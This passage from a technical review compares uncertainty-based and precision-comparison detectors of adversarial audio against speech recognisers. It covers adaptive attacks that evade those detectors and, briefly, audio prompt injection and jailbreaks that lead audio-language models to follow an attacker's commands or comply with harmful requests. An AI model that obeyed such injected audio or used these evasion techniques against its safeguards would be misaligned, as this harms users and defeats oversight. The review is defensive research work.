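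The neural network had the highest average accuracy on targeted attacks, 92.6%. It missed only 15% of untargeted attacks, but in 17 of the 21 tests it rejected 51 of the 100 benign clips, which is too many for a voice assistant to be usable.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Accuracy figures from balanced tests, with one attack for every benign clip, say little about daily use, where nearly all recordings are benign. Let $\pi$ be the share of recordings that are attacks, $d$ the share of attacks that the detector catches and $f$ the share of benign recordings that it flags. The probability that a flagged recording really is an attack is

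$$\Pr(\text{attack} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{d\,\pi}{d\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}.$$

Suppose one utterance in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector flags 90% of attacks and 1% of benign speech. In 10,000 utterances, it would flag about 100 benign ones and, on average, 0.9 attacks. That is about 110 false alarms for every attack detected, so less than 1% of flagged recordings would be attacks.

The ratio is much worse at the mean-median detector's error rates. A 12% false alarm rate would produce about 1,200 false alarms per attack caught, and the 20% rate for noisy speech would produce about 2,000. Only a lower false alarm rate would improve the ratio much, since the detector already catches more than 99% of targeted attacks.

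To bring the ratio down to one false alarm per true alarm, the detector could flag at most 0.009% of benign recordings. A test with 100 benign recordings is too small to measure such a low rate, since even a detector that flags none of them could have an actual false alarm rate of 3%. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 benign recordings with no false alarms.

The developer of a voice assistant can get fewer false alarms per attack caught by checking only commands that could do harm, such as purchases or unlocking a door. If these make up 100 of the 10,000 utterances and the attacker always aims at one of them, the detector in the first example produces about one false alarm per attack caught. A detector with the 12% false alarm rate that the mean-median detector had on clean speech would produce about twelve. The system could ask the owner to confirm any command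 the detector flags.

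## Comparing outputs at different numerical precisions

DistriBlock needs the recogniser's output probabilities, but some speech software returns only text. Pizarro and colleagues' 2026 method, Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP), compares finished transcripts, like the earlier dropout detector. It runs the same network three times, changing only how coarsely the computer rounds its numbers instead of switching off neurons. The three transcripts nearly always match for benign speech but differ for many attacked recordings.

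### Three formats for the same number

Neural networks usually compute with floating-point numbers, a binary form of scientific notation. The exponent sets the size of a number and the fraction sets its digits. PVP uses three common formats.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest number | Gap between neighbouring numbers just above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.00000012 |
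| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.00098 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.0078 |

FP16 and BF16 take half the memory of FP32 and run faster on most recent hardware. BF16 covers almost the same range as FP32 but is the least precise of the three. PVP changes only the number format used for calculations and leaves the trained model as it is. Some operations still use higher precision. For example, a matrix multiplication may take rounded inputs but add up the products in FP32.

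Pizarro and colleagues hypothesised that attacked recordings are more sensitive than benign ones to changes in numerical precision. Rounding should matter most where two letters have nearly equal scores. Suppose an attacker working in FP32 has raised the target letter's raw score to 5.013 at one time step, just above the true letter's 5.009. FP16 rounds these scores to 5.0117 and 5.0078, so the target stays ahead. BF16 can represent 5.0 and 5.03125 but nothing in between, so both scores round to 5.0 and the letters tie. In a benign recording, a letter that leads by 9.2 to 4.1 stays ahead in all three formats.

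In a real network, rounding happens in many layers, so the errors can add up and shift a close decision in either direction. An attack computed in BF16 can also fail at the higher precision of FP32, because the perturbation may rely on rounding errors that don't occur in FP32.

### From three transcripts to one score

The precision-diversity score is the average word error rate between the transcripts. If $f_{p_i}(x)$ is the transcript of recording $x$ at precision $p_i$, and there are $K$ precisions,

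$$D(x) = \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{1 \le i < j \le K} \text{WER}\big(f_{p_i}(x), f_{p_j}(x)\big).$$

Three precisions give three pairs of outputs to compare. The online demo for *Precision Varying Prediction* includes a recording of the words "Robin Fitzooth" that an attack causes to be transcribed as "and one more this morning". The example here uses invented transcripts to show how the score works for such a recording.

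| Precision | Transcript |
|---|---|
| FP32 | and one more this morning |
| FP16 | and one more the morning |
| BF16 | robin fits this morning |

With the earlier row of each pair as the reference, FP32 and FP16 differ by one word in five (20%), FP32 and BF16 by three edits (60%), and FP16 and BF16 by four (80%). The score is the average, 53%. With the later row as the reference, it would be 65%, because the edits in the two BF16 comparisons would be divided by four words instead of five. The defender has to keep the order fixed so that scores are comparable.

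If the unaltered recording is transcribed as "robin fitzooth" all three times, its score is zero. But if BF16 splits the unusual name into "fitz tooth", the transcript differs from the two-word reference by one substitution and one insertion, an error rate of 100%. The average over the three pairs is then 67%, higher than for the attacked recording, so a single harmless change in a short command can look like an attack.

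As in the digit study, a Gaussian detector fitted to benign scores makes the decision.

### Many attacks fail at another precision

Pizarro and colleagues trained four kinds of English recogniser on LibriSpeech: a CTC model built on wav2vec 2.0, an encoder-decoder with recurrent layers (called seq2seq in the paper), a transformer and Whisper. They trained each kind once in every format, and added six German models of the first two kinds. For each model, they then attacked 100 recordings in the format used for training, giving every recording its own target sentence.

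The table shows how many of the 100 Carlini-Wagner attacks produced exactly the target sentence when the model ran in each format.

| Model, with training and attack format | Run in FP32 | Run in FP16 | Run in BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTC, FP32 | 100 | 72 | 17 |
| CTC, FP16 | 85 | 100 | 17 |
| CTC, BF16 | 30 | 33 | 100 |
| seq2seq, FP32 | 100 | 52 | 23 |
| seq2seq, FP16 | 5 | 99 | 3 |
| seq2seq, BF16 | 2 | 2 | 100 |
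| Transformer, FP32 | 100 | 65 | 43 |
| Transformer, FP16 | 60 | 100 | 44 |
| Transformer, BF16 | 14 | 70 | 100 |
| Whisper, FP32 | 100 | 28 | 39 |
| Whisper, FP16 | 69 | 92 | 57 |
| Whisper, BF16 | 37 | 12 | 100 |

Almost every attack works when the model runs in the format used to compute the attack. When the model runs in another format, the number that still work ranges from 2 to 85. Attacks on the seq2seq models trained in FP16 and BF16 are the most fragile, while transformers and Whisper resist less consistently. Pizarro and colleagues note that changing the format tends to protect models trained in BF16 the most. They always computed the attack in the training format, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of training in BF16 from the effect of computing the attack in BF16.

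An attack that misses its exact target can still produce most of the target text. When attacks computed on the CTC model in FP32 were run in BF16, 83 missed the exact target, but only 26% of all target words were wrong. Whisper tended to lose the whole sentence. When attacks computed in FP32 were run in FP16, 72 failed and the word error rate against the target was 79%. One likely reason is that Whisper predicts each token from the ones before it, so one changed token can change the rest of the sentence. A CTC model chooses its letters frame by frame, so an error in one place has less effect on the others.

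PVP can also work without a detector, by choosing the format at random for each recording. Pizarro and colleagues describe this as robustness for free, but the protection is partial. Between 34% and 73% of the Carlini-Wagner attacks on English speech still produced the attacker's exact text under random selection. The random choice matches the attacker's format a third of the time, and an attacker who can repeat a command gets several chances. The measurements also compare the output only with the attacker's text, so they do not show how often the system transcribed the speaker's own words.

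### Benign speech rarely changes, with one exception

Changing the numerical format has almost no effect on how accurately most models transcribe ordinary speech. On clean LibriSpeech recordings, the CTC model trained in FP32 got 2.04% of the words wrong when run in FP32 or FP16, and 2.05% in BF16. The Whisper model trained in FP32 got 2.03% wrong in all three formats.

The seq2seq models trained in FP32 and FP16 made more errors when run in BF16, although Pizarro and colleagues call the differences on LibriSpeech as a whole negligible. The FP32-trained model's error rate rose from 2.80% to 3.49%. The FP16-trained model's rate nearly doubled, from 2.92% to 5.75%, and on the harder recordings it rose from 8.72% to 11.97%. The error rate of the seq2seq model trained in BF16 stayed between 2.65% and 2.68% in every format.

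This exception also matters for detection. The share of sentences with at least one mistake rose from 32% to 59% on the FP16-trained seq2seq model, so the transcript must have changed for at least 27% of clean benign recordings. A rule that flagged every disagreement would reject all of those recordings. Developers should check that a model works equally well in all three formats before using PVP.

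### Detection on English speech

The detection test used 200 attacked English recordings per model, half of them Carlini-Wagner and half psychoacoustic, and 200 benign ones. Pizarro and colleagues included DistriBlock, which had not been tested on Whisper before. All values in the table are AUROCs, and each range covers the three training formats.

| Recogniser | PVP, Carlini-Wagner | PVP, psychoacoustic | PVP, both attacks | DistriBlock, both attacks |
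|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTC | 0.86–0.92 | 0.91–0.95 | 0.91–0.95 | 0.99 |
| seq2seq | 0.90–0.99 | 0.93–0.98 | 0.91–0.98 | 0.96–0.97 |
| Transformer | 0.85–0.93 | 0.63–0.64 | 0.75–0.78 | 0.97 |
| Whisper | 0.70–0.95 | 0.77–0.84 | 0.77–0.86 | 0.94–0.99 |

DistriBlock is the more dependable of the two. Its results are close to those Pizarro and colleagues reported in 2024. The new test extends the finding to a widely used recogniser, but it is not an independent replication, because two researchers worked on both DistriBlock and PVP. It also leaves out the three untargeted attacks, on which DistriBlock had performed much worse.

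PVP matches or slightly beats DistriBlock on only two of the seq2seq models. On the transformers and Whisper, it also does worse than noise flooding and temporal dependency. Pizarro and colleagues think this is probably because these models are large and pre-trained, with mixed precision built into their design. Pre-training can't be the whole explanation, because PVP works well on the CTC model, which is built on a pre-trained wav2vec 2.0 encoder.

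PVP's performance may also depend on how loud the perturbation is. On the transformers, the psychoacoustic attack made the noise louder than in the Carlini-Wagner examples it started from, lowering the segmental SNR from about 28 decibels to between 24 and 25, and PVP's AUROC dropped from at least 0.85 to 0.64 or less. The noise also became louder and detection got worse on the Whisper models trained in FP32 and BF16. On the third Whisper model and all three CTC models, the noise became quieter and detection improved. A little more noise may make the target so much more likely than the true text that rounding errors can't change the output. In the digit study, entropy likewise detected smaller perturbations more easily. The link between loudness and PVP's performance is only a correlation across a few models, though, and nobody has tested it by varying loudness alone.

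### An almost binary detector

Unlike entropy, the precision-diversity score is zero for nearly every benign recording. For Whisper trained in FP16, the benign scores had a mean of 0.11 and a standard deviation of 1.57, presumably in percentage points. Scores of zero for 199 of the 200 benign reference recordings and about 22 for the other would produce these values.

If almost all benign scores are zero, the AUROC follows from a single number. Let $a$ be the share of attacked recordings on which the transcripts disagree at all. In a random pair of one attacked and one benign recording, the attacked one scores higher with probability $a$. Otherwise the two tie at zero, which counts as half:

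$$\text{AUROC} \approx a + \frac{1-a}{2} = \frac{1+a}{2}$$

This fits the published results well. Of the psychoacoustic attacks on the three transformers, 29%, 26% and 25% failed in the format that disrupted them most. From these rates, the formula gives AUROCs of about 0.64, 0.63 and 0.63, compared with reported values of 0.64, 0.64 and 0.63. For the Carlini-Wagner attack on the CTC model trained in FP32, a failure rate of 83% gives 0.92, the same as reported.

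The low AUROCs on transformers thus mean that about three quarters of the psychoacoustic attacks produced the same text in all three formats. No threshold can catch these attacks, because they score the same as ordinary speech. A more sensitive comparison would have to use the probabilities behind the text, and PVP would then lose its main practical advantage.

An AUROC of 0.92 may nevertheless understate how useful this comparison is. On the CTC model, the mean and spread of the benign scores are consistent with only two of the 200 being non-zero. If so, flagging any disagreement would catch at least 83% of the Carlini-Wagner attacks at a false alarm rate of around 1%. Pizarro and colleagues do not report detection rates at a fixed threshold for either method, so it is unclear which would catch more attacks at the low false alarm rates that a voice assistant needs. They also fitted and tested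 the English detectors on audiobooks without added background noise. Noise could produce close decisions in benign speech too, and rounding would then change more transcripts.

### Combining disagreement with entropy

PVP and DistriBlock react to different signs of an attack, so Pizarro and colleagues combined them. The first combination describes each recording by two numbers, its precision-diversity score and its mean entropy. The detector fits a two-dimensional normal distribution to the benign recordings and flags any recording with a low density under it. For a pair of scores $s$, with benign mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, low density is equivalent to a large value of

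$$d^2 = (s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu).$$

If the two scores are uncorrelated on benign speech, $d^2$ is the sum of their squared distances from the mean, measured in standard deviations. Suppose a recording is 2.3 standard deviations from the mean in entropy and 2.4 in disagreement. Neither distance reaches 2.58, the cut-off for 1% false alarms with a single normally distributed score. But $d^2$ is 5.29 + 5.76 = 11.05, which exceeds the two-dimensional cut-off of 9.21.

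Real precision scores are mostly zero with a few large values, so they are far from normally distributed. In practice, the combined detector probably flags a recording if its transcripts clearly disagree, and otherwise decides mainly by entropy.

The second combination fits a three-dimensional normal distribution to the mean entropies at the three precisions and uses no transcripts. Pizarro and colleagues tested both combinations on German speech from Common Voice, with 100 benign recordings and 100 Carlini-Wagner attacks for each of the three CTC models.

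| Training format | PVP | DistriBlock | Entropy and disagreement | Entropy at three precisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| FP16 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| BF16 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

Adding disagreement to entropy improves detection on all three models. On the FP32 model, the share of pairs in which a benign recording looks more suspicious than an attacked one falls from 5% to 1%. Entropy alone, measured at three precisions, does no better than DistriBlock, which runs the model once, so the gain seems to come from comparing the transcripts rather than from running the model more often.

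Disagreement between transcripts produced at different precisions can add information when an attack leaves the top letters almost tied in only two of 100 frames. Mean entropy barely rises, but rounding may change the letter chosen in one of those frames and so change the text. Conversely, an attack may spread some probability over many wrong letters while the target letter stays well ahead in every frame, so the entropy is unusual but the transcripts agree.

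In the digit study, measures of disagreement seemed to offer little beyond entropy, but Däubener and colleagues compared the two without combining them. The German result suggests that combining them is the better way to use disagreement. The evidence is still thin, because the gains are between 0.02 and 0.04, and an AUROC of 0.95 from 100 recordings of each kind has a standard error of about 0.016. Pizarro and colleagues also report the combination only for CTC models, where PVP already works well alone, and not for transformers or Whisper. An attacker who optimises against the combined detector can still get past it, but has to add considerably louder noise.

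### What each detector needs

Mean entropy takes one pass through the recogniser but requires access to the token distributions. PVP needs only the output text, but it takes at least three passes, and the defender must be able to choose the numerical format. The company that runs the recogniser can do this, as can anyone who has the model on their own machine. A customer who sends audio to a commercial service receives the text but usually cannot choose the format.

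The extra passes take little time. On a data-centre graphics card with a CTC model, PVP took an average of 0.08 seconds per recording, compared with 7.36 seconds for noise flooding. It also uses only three passes, while the dropout detector uses 50. PVP's speed advantage would be smaller on hardware without fast BF16 support.

PVP also has no strict minimum recording length. Temporal dependency, by contrast, failed on recordings of one or two words, so Pizarro and colleagues had to exclude them from its evaluation. But PVP's score is coarse on recordings this short, as the "Robin Fitzooth" example shows.

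### Universal attacks on Whisper remain untested

The PVP experiments tested Whisper only against perturbations computed for individual recordings. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published test of an uncertainty-based detector on the universal segments that silence Whisper. In Raina and colleagues' *Muting Whisper* (2024), these segments worked on more than 97% of unseen recordings, as well as on other kinds of speech and when Whisper was translating. Wong and Shen later made such segments for small models harder to hear while keeping most of their effect.

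PVP would probably do badly against these attacks. A segment that works on nearly any recording is unlikely to depend on small differences between scores, so it may well survive a change of numerical precision. Whisper would then return three empty transcripts, which agree perfectly. The word error rate is undefined for an empty reference, so the defender would need a separate rule for empty transcripts. A simple check for recordings that contain audible speech but produce no text might be more useful than any uncertainty score.

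Reif, Bonasera and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Universal Adversarial Attack on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, built a detector for a different universal attack. Their attack uses a genetic algorithm to find a four-second pattern of noise bursts, which repeats throughout the recording and causes transcription errors in wav2vec 2.0 and, to a lesser extent, Whisper. The intended setting is maritime radio, where standard phrases make transcripts predictable. Their detector is a small neural network trained on labelled examples to distinguish attacked text from normal text. It uses only the transcript and does not measure uncertainty, so it would have little evidence of an attack if the attacker chose a fluent, ordinary sentence as the target.

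### Confident answers from speech language models

Researchers have tested a few related detectors on speech language models, with weaker results. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, attacked 13 such models. The attacker alters audio that a user later gives to the assistant, such as a recording to summarise. The alteration imitates the echo of a room. It makes the model ignore the user's request and follow the attacker's instead, for example by sending an email or downloading a file. Average success rates were between 79% and 96%.

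One of their detectors hides part of the audio from the model and measures how much the output distribution changes. If $p$ is the distribution with the full audio and $m$ the one with some audio tokens masked, the score is

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \text{KL}(m \,\|\, p).$$

The detector treats the masked pass as a second draw, and for two draws its score is four times the expected pairwise KL divergence. The AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.85, depending on how much audio the detector masked. At the threshold where false alarms and missed attacks are equally common, both rates were between 21% and 36%. When Chen, Wang and colleagues distorted the audio instead of masking it, for example by filtering or resampling, the AUROC stayed below 0.6.

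They attribute the poor results to overconfidence. The attack draws the model's attention to the altered audio, and the model then produces the attacker's text with high probability even if some of that audio is missing. Asking the model to check its own answer against the user's request caught only 28% of attacks, with 4% false alarms. A classifier that compared how much attention the model paid to the audio and to the user's request found 93% of the attacks, and 98% of the recordings it flagged were attacks. Unlike a Gaussian detector on entropy, that classifier needs access to the inside of the model and attacked examples for training.

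*SoundBreak* (2026) tested models that answer questions about videos with sound, and measured their confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of all tokens in an answer. The combined attack succeeded in 96% of cases but lowered this confidence only from 0.930 to 0.850. *SoundBreak* concludes that such attacks would be difficult to detect by monitoring output uncertainty.

That conclusion is plausible, but the averages alone do not establish it. Measured as mean negative log-probability per token, the same change is more than a doubling, from 0.073 to 0.163. Another attack in the study, which targeted the model's attention to sound, lowered confidence from 0.935 to 0.712. Whether a detector could use such differences depends on how much confidence varies between benign answers. On a second dataset, however, confidence under attack differed from normal by at most 0.01, so a detector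 based on this score would have almost no difference to detect.

In *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied perturbations that make Qwen2-Audio comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. A classifier that used only the input separated attacked from clean audio as well as one that used the model's internal values. They caution that their internal detector recognises this family of perturbations, not necessarily successful attacks. A detector trained on attacked audio may therefore miss a new type of perturbation, even one that has the same effect on the model.

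## Attacks optimised to evade uncertainty detectors

In most detection tests so far, the attacker did not try to evade the detector. Adaptive attacks, which are also optimised to keep the detector's score normal, have evaded most of the uncertainty detectors that researchers have tried them on. The important measure is therefore how much extra noise an attack needs to evade the detector. Published estimates for speech differ widely, partly because some of the attacks were poorly optimised.

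### Adding the detector's score to the loss

To use gradient descent, an attacker needs to know how a small change in each audio sample affects the quantity to be controlled. Entropy is easy to control in this way because it is a smooth function of the output probabilities. If $z_i$ is the raw value that the network gives to token $i$ before the softmax, then

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_i} = -p_i\,(\ln p_i + H).$$

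For the ambiguous sound in the earlier example, with probabilities (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and an entropy of 0.943, the derivatives of the entropy with respect to the three tokens' raw values are −0.125, −0.011 and 0.136. Raising the first token's raw value therefore lowers the entropy, and raising the third's increases it. The attacker can trace these effects back through the network to the audio, as with the transcription loss.

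Making the entropy as low as possible would be a mistake, because a Gaussian detector also flags scores that are unusually low. In their adaptive attack on DistriBlock, Pizarro and colleagues therefore aimed for the mean benign score $\bar{s}$ and minimised

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\,\lvert \bar{s} - s(x+\delta) \rvert.$$

Here $L_{\text{attack}}$ is the loss of the ordinary attack, $s(x+\delta)$ is the attacked recording's score and $\alpha$ is the weight given to evasion. If the detector takes a vote among several scores, the attacker adds up the distances for all of them. To evade the neural-network detector, the attacker pushes its output towards 1, the value for a benign recording.

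### Random draws and finished transcripts

Sampling makes this harder because the attacker does not know which neurons or weights the defender will draw. Attackers usually draw some at random, average the predictions and follow the gradient of the loss on that average. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, point out that some researchers instead average the gradients of the loss for each draw, which gives a weaker attack with the usual convex losses. A detector tested only against this weaker attack may look better than it is.

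Detectors that compare transcripts pose a different problem, because edit distances give the attacker no gradient to follow. As in the dropout-robust attack on Jayashankar and colleagues' detector, the way round this is to make every version of the model output the target text. To evade precision comparison, Pizarro and colleagues minimised

$$\lVert \delta \rVert + c \cdot \frac{1}{3} \sum_{p} L\big(f_p(x+\delta), \hat{y}\big),$$

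where $p$ runs over the three number formats and $L$ is the transcription loss for the target text $\hat{y}$. Temporal dependency is also beatable. According to Pizarro and colleagues, another group evaded it in 2020 by preserving the consistency over time that it checks.

All these attacks need one perturbation that works on several versions of the model or on several pieces of the recording. That usually takes more noise than fooling a single fixed network.

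### Ten image detectors in 2017

Researchers had optimised attacks on image classifiers to evade detectors before anyone published an uncertainty detector for speech. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers and evaded all of them. Five gave no extra protection against an attacker who knew the detector, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images.

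One of the ten was Feinman and colleagues' dropout detector, which relies on the variance of the class probabilities. With 30 passes per image, it detected 75% of ordinary Carlini-Wagner attacks on handwritten digits and 95% of those on small colour photographs.

Carlini and Wagner first treated "adversarial" as an eleventh class, whose value exceeded all others when the variance was too high. This attack largely failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. They attributed the failure to the loss, whose two parts no single weight could balance. The variance comes from probabilities, which can change by several orders of magnitude during the search, while the raw network outputs change much less.

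They then dropped the variance from the loss. They sampled a set of networks with different neurons switched off and searched for one perturbation that made all of them output the target class. This attack succeeded in 98% of cases, whereas the first attempt alone would have made the detector look fairly robust.

Evading detection required larger changes to the images. The average distance from the original digit rose from 2.05 to 3.68, or about 5 decibels, which brought the changes close to what people can notice. On the colour photographs, the distance grew about fivefold, or 14 decibels, but the changes remained invisible. Carlini and Wagner called dropout the only one of the ten defences that they had not completely broken.

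Carlini and Wagner's attack also worked without the target network's exact weights. Attacks computed on one digit-recognition network worked on another, trained on different data, in 90% of cases, and in 98% with 15% more distortion. Attacks may transfer less easily between speech recognisers. When Pizarro and colleagues tested targeted attacks made for one recogniser on others, the word error rate against the attacker's text stayed close to 100%, so the attacks mostly failed to produce that text.

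### Later attacks on Bayesian networks

*Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning* (2017) reported that a Bayesian network's uncertainty rose with the strength of the attack, and recommended using it for detection. It also found that uncertainty looked very similar for adversarial changes and random noise, so a detector may struggle to tell the two apart. *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings* (2018) showed that some adversarial images look like the originals, fool a Bayesian network and leave its uncertainty measures unchanged.

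*Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2018) reports results more favourable to the defender. A prior network outputs a distribution over probability distributions in one pass, so its uncertainty can be estimated without sampling. The attacks in that study were designed to change the predicted class without changing entropy or mutual information. This was difficult against suitably secured prior networks, even with full access to the model. Attackers without access failed to evade any of the detectors, including those based on ordinary networks and on dropout.

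Feng and colleagues tested Bayesian image classifiers much more thoroughly. They used Monte Carlo dropout, newer approximations and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that approaches the true posterior if it runs long enough but is practical only for small networks. Each network could reject the images on which its predictive entropy was highest. A simple PGD attack defeated this defence on every network, although it was designed only to cause mistakes, not to control the entropy.

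Even Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which gave the best available posterior, did not make detection reliable in these image experiments. If crude sampling caused the digit study's erratic disagreement scores, a better posterior might improve them, but it might still not make detection reliable.

Feng and colleagues also re-examined the code behind earlier claims, found implementation errors, and saw no evidence of built-in robustness after correcting them. They list Smith and Gal's cats-and-dogs experiment among the results they refute, so there is now less support for preferring mutual information to entropy. They accept the theoretical argument in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* that gradients vanish with unlimited data, but not its experimental evidence that real networks are robust.

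An attacker can also raise uncertainty on purpose. Feng and colleagues altered ordinary images so that Bayesian networks flagged them as unfamiliar and rejected them. The same method could make a voice assistant reject its owner's commands.

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, give a general recipe for controlling a Bayesian model's uncertainty. The attacker chooses a target value $G^*$, such as the typical entropy of benign inputs, and minimises $(\mu(x') - G^*)^2$, where $\mu(x')$ is the model's value for the altered input $x'$. The gradient is

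$$2\,\big(\mu(x') - G^*\big)\,\nabla \mu(x'),$$

a product of two averages over the posterior. The attacker estimates each average from its own set of random draws, because using the same draws for both would bias the product. This requires samples from the posterior but no exact formula for it, so the method also works on the approximate networks that people use in practice. In the main setting, the attacker knows the whole model.

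A second attack by Arce and colleagues steers the entire predictive distribution towards one the attacker has chosen. In principle, the attacker could choose a distribution that gives a wrong answer the highest probability but has the entropy of a typical benign input. The researchers tested the attack on regression and classification but not on speech, where the attacker has to control a series of distributions and a decoder turns them into text.

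There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that detecting attacks is easier than building a classifier that resists them. Feng and colleagues cite a 2022 proof that a robust detector could be turned into a robust classifier, although doing so takes too much computation to be practical. Attempts to build robust classifiers have failed for a decade, so a claim to have a robust detector deserves as much scrutiny as a claim to have a robust classifier.

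### The adaptive attack on DistriBlock

Pizarro and colleagues tested their detector against an attacker who knew about it. They took 100 finished Carlini-Wagner examples for each recogniser and optimised them for another 1,000 steps with the loss given above, at $\alpha = 0.3$. The perturbation limit stayed fixed for 500 steps and then fell gradually. Each attack targeted the score that had worked best on that recogniser.

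The table compares this main attack with a quieter one from the supplement, which targets two scores together. The decibel columns give the segmental SNR, where lower values mean more noise. "Background noise" refers to what the researchers added to benign clips in their other tests.

| Recogniser | Ordinary attack (dB) | Background noise (dB) | Main adaptive attack (dB) | AUROC | Two-score attack (dB) | AUROC |
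|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian LSTM | 17.8 | −3.7 | −1.5 | 0.34 | 16.0 | 0.80 |
| English LSTM | 14.9 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 14.1 | 0.85 |
| English LSTM with language model | 17.5 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 0.43 | 17.3 | 0.87 |
| Mandarin wav2vec | 22.2 | 5.3 | −4.3 | 0.38 | 21.9 | 0.52 |
| German wav2vec | 20.6 | −2.7 | −13.0 | 0.26 | 17.6 | 0.44 |
| Mandarin transformer | 31.9 | 5.3 | −1.1 | 0.29 | 27.6 | 0.53 |
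| English transformer with language model | 27.9 | 2.8 | −0.2 | 0.25 | 22.8 | 0.76 |

The main attack defeats the detector on all seven recognisers, and the output still matches the attacker's text almost perfectly. Voting and the neural network hardly help. When the attacker targeted them directly, they averaged between 50% and 61% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The one exception was the vote among nine scores on the German recogniser, which was still 90% accurate.

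The noise in attacks optimised to evade the detectors is 14 to 34 decibels louder than in the ordinary attack. Pizarro and colleagues conclude that an attacker can avoid detection only by making the noise louder.

But AUROCs well below 0.5 suggest that the main attack pushed the scores closer to the benign mean than benign scores usually are. This was more than it needed to do, because an attacker only has to keep the scores within the normal range. Carlini and Wagner had allowed for this in their attack on another of Feinman and colleagues' features, which measures how close an image lies to the training data. Their penalty fell to zero once the attacked image looked more typical than half of the training images, so further optimisation could focus on reducing the distortion. A similar rule might have made the attack on DistriBlock quieter.

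### Quieter attacks in the supplement

Pizarro and colleagues tried five other versions of the attack. When they lowered the noise limit after every success, the noise stayed close to its ordinary level, but the AUROC remained between 0.85 and 1.00. When they instead raised $\alpha$ by 20% after every success, the AUROC fell to 0.47 at 6.6 decibels on the Italian LSTM but was still 0.98 at 15.9 decibels on the English transformer.

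Two versions had goals that partly conflicted with the attack. One required the attacked recording's token distributions to match the original's at every time step, but a perfect match would make the recogniser output the speaker's own words. The other required the changes from one step to the next to match the original, which makes the new sentence follow the rhythm of the old one. The AUROC stayed above 0.95 on nearly every recogniser for both versions, but given these conflicts, this is weak evidence that the detector is robust.

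The remaining version targets both the mean median and the mean KL divergence between successive steps. It lowers the AUROC close to chance on three recognisers: 0.52 on the Mandarin wav2vec system, 0.44 on the German one and 0.53 on the Mandarin transformer. The noise on these systems is only 0.3, 3.0 and 4.4 decibels louder than in the ordinary attack, which contradicts the claim that evasion requires loud noise. On the other four recognisers, the AUROC stays between 0.76 and 0.87, so the detector still partly works.

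The supplement does not state whether this AUROC is for the mean median, the mean KL divergence or a combination of the two. If it is for the mean median, the main attack was far louder than necessary, because a recording that keeps both scores normal also keeps the mean median normal. If it is for the KL divergence alone, the mean median might still catch these attacks.

The scale of the two scores gives some reason to suspect the second case. A median probability can be as small as one in a million, so its distance from the benign mean would be tiny compared with the transcription loss. KL divergence is much larger and would dominate the evasion term. The same kind of problem spoiled Carlini and Wagner's first attack on dropout, and an attacker could probably avoid it by using the logarithm of the median. The code for DistriBlock is public, so other researchers could settle the question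 by measuring both scores on these recordings.

### Evading precision comparison and the combined detectors

In 2026 Pizarro and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on precision comparison, DistriBlock with mean entropy, and the two combinations. They used the three German CTC models, 100 benign recordings and 1,000 optimisation steps per attack. Every attack produced exactly the target sentence. The ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack on these models has a segmental SNR of 19.0 to 20.0 decibels.

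| Detector | AUROC, ordinary attack | AUROC, adaptive attack | Segmental SNR, adaptive attack (dB) | Added noise (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision comparison | 0.86–0.94 | 0.47–0.48 | 17.4 to 18.8 | 1.0–2.4 |
| DistriBlock | 0.95–0.96 | 0.68–0.70 | 14.5 to 15.3 | 4.4–5.0 |
| Entropy and disagreement | 0.98–0.99 | 0.63–0.64 | 8.4 to 10.1 | 9.7–11.7 |
| Entropy at three precisions | 0.95–0.96 | 0.47–0.53 | −0.5 to 3.6 | 16.2–19.5 |

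Precision comparison gives almost no protection against an informed attacker. Its AUROC of 0.48 is consistent with every attacked recording producing the same text in all three formats. The score would then be zero for all the attacks and for about 96% of the benign recordings. Those ties count as half, and the other 4% of benign recordings count as zero because they score higher than any attack, so the AUROC would be 0.96 / 2 = 0.48.

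DistriBlock kept more of its ability to detect attacks, with an AUROC of about 0.7, but this attack was also much quieter than the main 2024 attack. On the German wav2vec recogniser tested in 2024, evading detection made the adversarial noise 34 decibels louder in the main setting and 3 decibels louder in the two-score setting. On similar German models in 2026, an increase of about 5 decibels was enough to weaken the detector considerably. These large differences probably depend at least as much on how the attack was optimised as on the detector.

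The combined detectors forced the attacker to add the most noise. Adding disagreement to entropy roughly doubled the increase in noise, measured in decibels, compared with DistriBlock, and the detector still did somewhat better than chance. Measuring entropy at three precisions required even more noise, possibly because a single perturbation then has to produce normal entropy at all three. Against ordinary attacks, this method had been no better than measuring entropy once, so a test with only those attacks would have missed its main advantage.

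The amount of noise these attacks need is also uncertain. The published loss covers only the transcripts at the three precisions, so it is unclear how the attacker controlled entropy. If the entropy term was badly scaled, a better attack might need much less noise. The test also used only CTC models, although precision comparison performed worst on transformers and Whisper.

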